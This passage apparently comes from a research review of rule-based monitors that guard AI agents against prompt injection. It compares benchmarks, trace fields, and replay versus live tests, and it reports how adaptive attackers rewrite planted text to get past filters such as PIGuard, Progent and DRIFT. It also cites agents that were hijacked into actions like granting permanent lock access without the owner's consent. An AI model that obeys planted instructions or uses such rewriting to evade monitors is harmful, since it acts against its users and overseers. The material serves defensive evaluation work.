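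The researchers then counted approvals in 1,980 recordings from τ-bench, the customer-service test set that Agent-C also used. The τ-bench instructions require the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing anything.

| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| User messages per run, on average | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
| Runs with an approval before the change | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |

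All 1,039 τ-bench approvals were replies to an agent message that contained no tool call, so they look like responses to a proposal rather than part of the original request. The rate ranges from 46.5% to 65.4% across two models and two kinds of business.

This shows that approvals can be recorded, but it doesn't show that an approval rule would rarely raise false alarms. About 88.7% of the τ-bench runs include a change, and roughly four in ten of those have no recognisable approval before it. Either the agent skipped the confirmation or the word matching missed it. In both cases the rule would fire even though nobody was attacking the agent. τ-bench also has no attack labels, so it can't be used to measure a detection rate. Kekatos and colleagues recommend building a test set that combines τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's labelled attacks.

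### Twelve fields for a usable trace

AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge don't record approvals, clock times, what each action changed, or whether it can be undone. A recipient or payee is identifiable in 38.8% of AgentDojo runs and 58.4% of STAC chains. The researchers therefore propose recording twelve fields with each event.

| Fields | What a rule could use them for |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | Time limits, such as an approval that expires after an hour |
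| `actor`, `session_id` | Deciding whose history counts, and how far back it goes |
| `tool`, `action`, `object`, `recipient` | Matching an action to the item and person it affects |
| `source`, `trust_domain` | Checking where a value came from and whether to rely on it |
| `approval_id` | Matching an approval to the action it covers |
| `state_before`, `state_after` | Seeing what the action changed |

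Current test sets record the tool and action, and sometimes the object and recipient. The harness has the other details when it makes a call, so they should be easy to log. But an `approval_id` field will stay empty if the user never has a chance to approve anything during the test.

The recorded attacks have no timestamps, so the researchers wrote their own logs to test time limits. One rule requires consent less than 24 hours old for an export, and MonPoly accepts an export 12 hours after the consent but flags one after 48 hours. MonPoly also gave the right verdict on all 1,400 traces the researchers generated for a wider set of policies. Because they designed the traces around those policies, this tests the logic but doesn't measure how well the rules detect attacks in practice.

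One example comes from recorded data in R-Judge, where an agent gives a dog-walker permanent access to a smart lock without the owner's consent. The general rules miss this, and their keyword list treats "grant" as a sign of approval. A rule written for this case catches it by requiring consent before the agent gives permanent access.

### What a firing does not show

Most of these results come from GPT-4o runs, and the forged-history test used only GPT-4o runs from the banking and workspace suites. The five general rules flagged 48.4% to 91.7% of successful attacks and 16.7% to 34.8% of benign runs across the 22 sets of undefended AgentDojo recordings, which also cover other models.

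A firing means only that a rule matched a call in a log. Replay can't measure how the agent would have reacted if a monitor had refused that call. A hijacked agent might have given up or tried to reach the same goal through another tool. An agent doing a benign task might still have found an acceptable way to finish. *Environment Steering* (2026) describes a harness that tells the agent which condition its call failed and what data to use instead. In the paper's example, the agent is about to disclose the wrong patient's Social Security number, and the message steers it back to the record the user asked for.

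The same applies to a second replay of AgentDojo's GPT-4o recordings, in Shavit's *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026). There, a model reads the user's request and plans the tools, arguments and order of calls that the task should need. Ordinary code then flags any departure from the plan. On the 76 test tasks, attack success fell from 45.7% to 3.3%, but the code flagged 40% of the benign ones. The list of allowed tools gave most of the protection, and the conditions on order caused the most false alarms. This suggests that prescribing the order of a whole task risks many false alarms, but it is weaker evidence about a rule that forbids one dangerous pair of calls.

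Shavit assumes that a flagged call never runs and that the agent finds no way around the refusal. A live pilot with a current agent was meant to check both assumptions but could not, because the follow-ups to the recorded attacks all failed even without a defence.

### Tests on running agents

Tests with a live agent can measure what the model attempts separately from what the monitor lets through. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested two small open-weight models behind a monitor that combines permissions for the current task with a rule on confidential data. The models proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of attacked runs, and the monitor let it through in 1.3% and 7.7%. The planted texts stayed the same throughout.

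They also tested monitors of different quality on 33 variants of harmful calls. A list of allowed tools would have admitted 27 of them, simple argument checks 18, more careful checks 6, and the task-specific monitor 1. A recording contains only the variant the attacker used, so a replay could easily miss a fault like the one in Invariant's recipient pattern.

A determined attacker will also change the planted text after a failure. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences against an attacker who sees only whether each attempt worked and uses a language model to rewrite the planted text over six rounds. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the success rate of attacks on PIGuard, a classifier that filters planted instructions, rose from 0.0% to 28.0%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of up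 to 50.0% against defences that had looked strong on fixed attacks, though these rates come from 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable.

Defences that restrict the agent's calls were more robust in Ma and colleagues' tests. The rewritten attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, compared with 52.4% against the undefended agent. Against DRIFT, which limits the agent to a sequence of calls derived from the user's request, the fixed attack succeeded 2.6% of the time and the rewritten attacks 6.4%. DRIFT also uses a model to judge whether text conflicts with the user's task, and an attacker can try to word the text to mislead that model. Rewording helps the attacker less against a check that examines only the calls, not the planted text.

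The difference was largest when the user left the choice of action to outside content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. PIGuard let through 54.2% of attacks on such tasks, compared with 17.3% when the request specified everything. Progent and DRIFT stayed at or below 11% in every group, partly because their policies often allowed only reading tools for these vague requests. This is safe, but it can also prevent the agent from doing the task. DRIFT reduced ordinary task completion by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini, and Progent reduced it by at most 7 on any model.

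ROPE is the closest live counterpart to the payee rule in that study. It accepts a sensitive argument only if its value traces back to the user. It also stayed at or below 11% in every group and reduced task completion by at most 7 points. Ma and several of the same colleagues built ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack adapted to target the part of Progent that looks most exposed, the model that can widen its policy. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time with no defence and 4.2% with Progent, while the adapted attack succeeded against Progent 2.6% of the time. The adapted attack may have done worse because disguising the harmful action as routine also made the text less persuasive to the agent. In these tests, Progent also sharply reduced the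 share of tasks completed under attack, from 45.2% to 27.1%.

The evidence is thin. Narisetty and colleagues used one hand-written attack and a weak 7-billion-parameter model, their paper has not been peer reviewed, and their company builds security tools on the same principle. *guardscope* (2026) describes their experiment as the only published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor, but that description leaves out the results from Ma and colleagues.

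A third adaptive test, in *Only What You've Signed up For*, distinguishes failures of enforcement from failures of policy. The attacker knew the defence and never succeeded when the policies were correct, but got through in around 10% of banking scenarios when a language model selected them.

| Test | Does an agent run? | Does the attack adapt? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kekatos and colleagues | No | Only in the forged-history test | Whether a rule fires |
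| Shavit | No, apart from a small pilot | No | Whether the code would flag the harmful call |
| Aljumaily and colleagues, open-weight models | Yes | No | Whether the harmful call gets through |
| Narisetty and colleagues | Yes | One attack written for Progent | Whether the attacker's goal succeeds |
| Ma and colleagues | Yes | Six rounds of rewriting | Whether the attacker's goal succeeds |
| Tiffany and colleagues, security test | No, the attacker already controls it | A model searches for a way through the policy | Whether any permitted sequence achieves the goal |

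Tether's replay falls between these types. It ran the recorded commands again in rebuilt environments, but there was no model to react when the monitor stopped a command.

Human attackers may still do better than automated ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The competition tested the models themselves, and nobody appears to have run a similar one against an agent protected by sequence rules.
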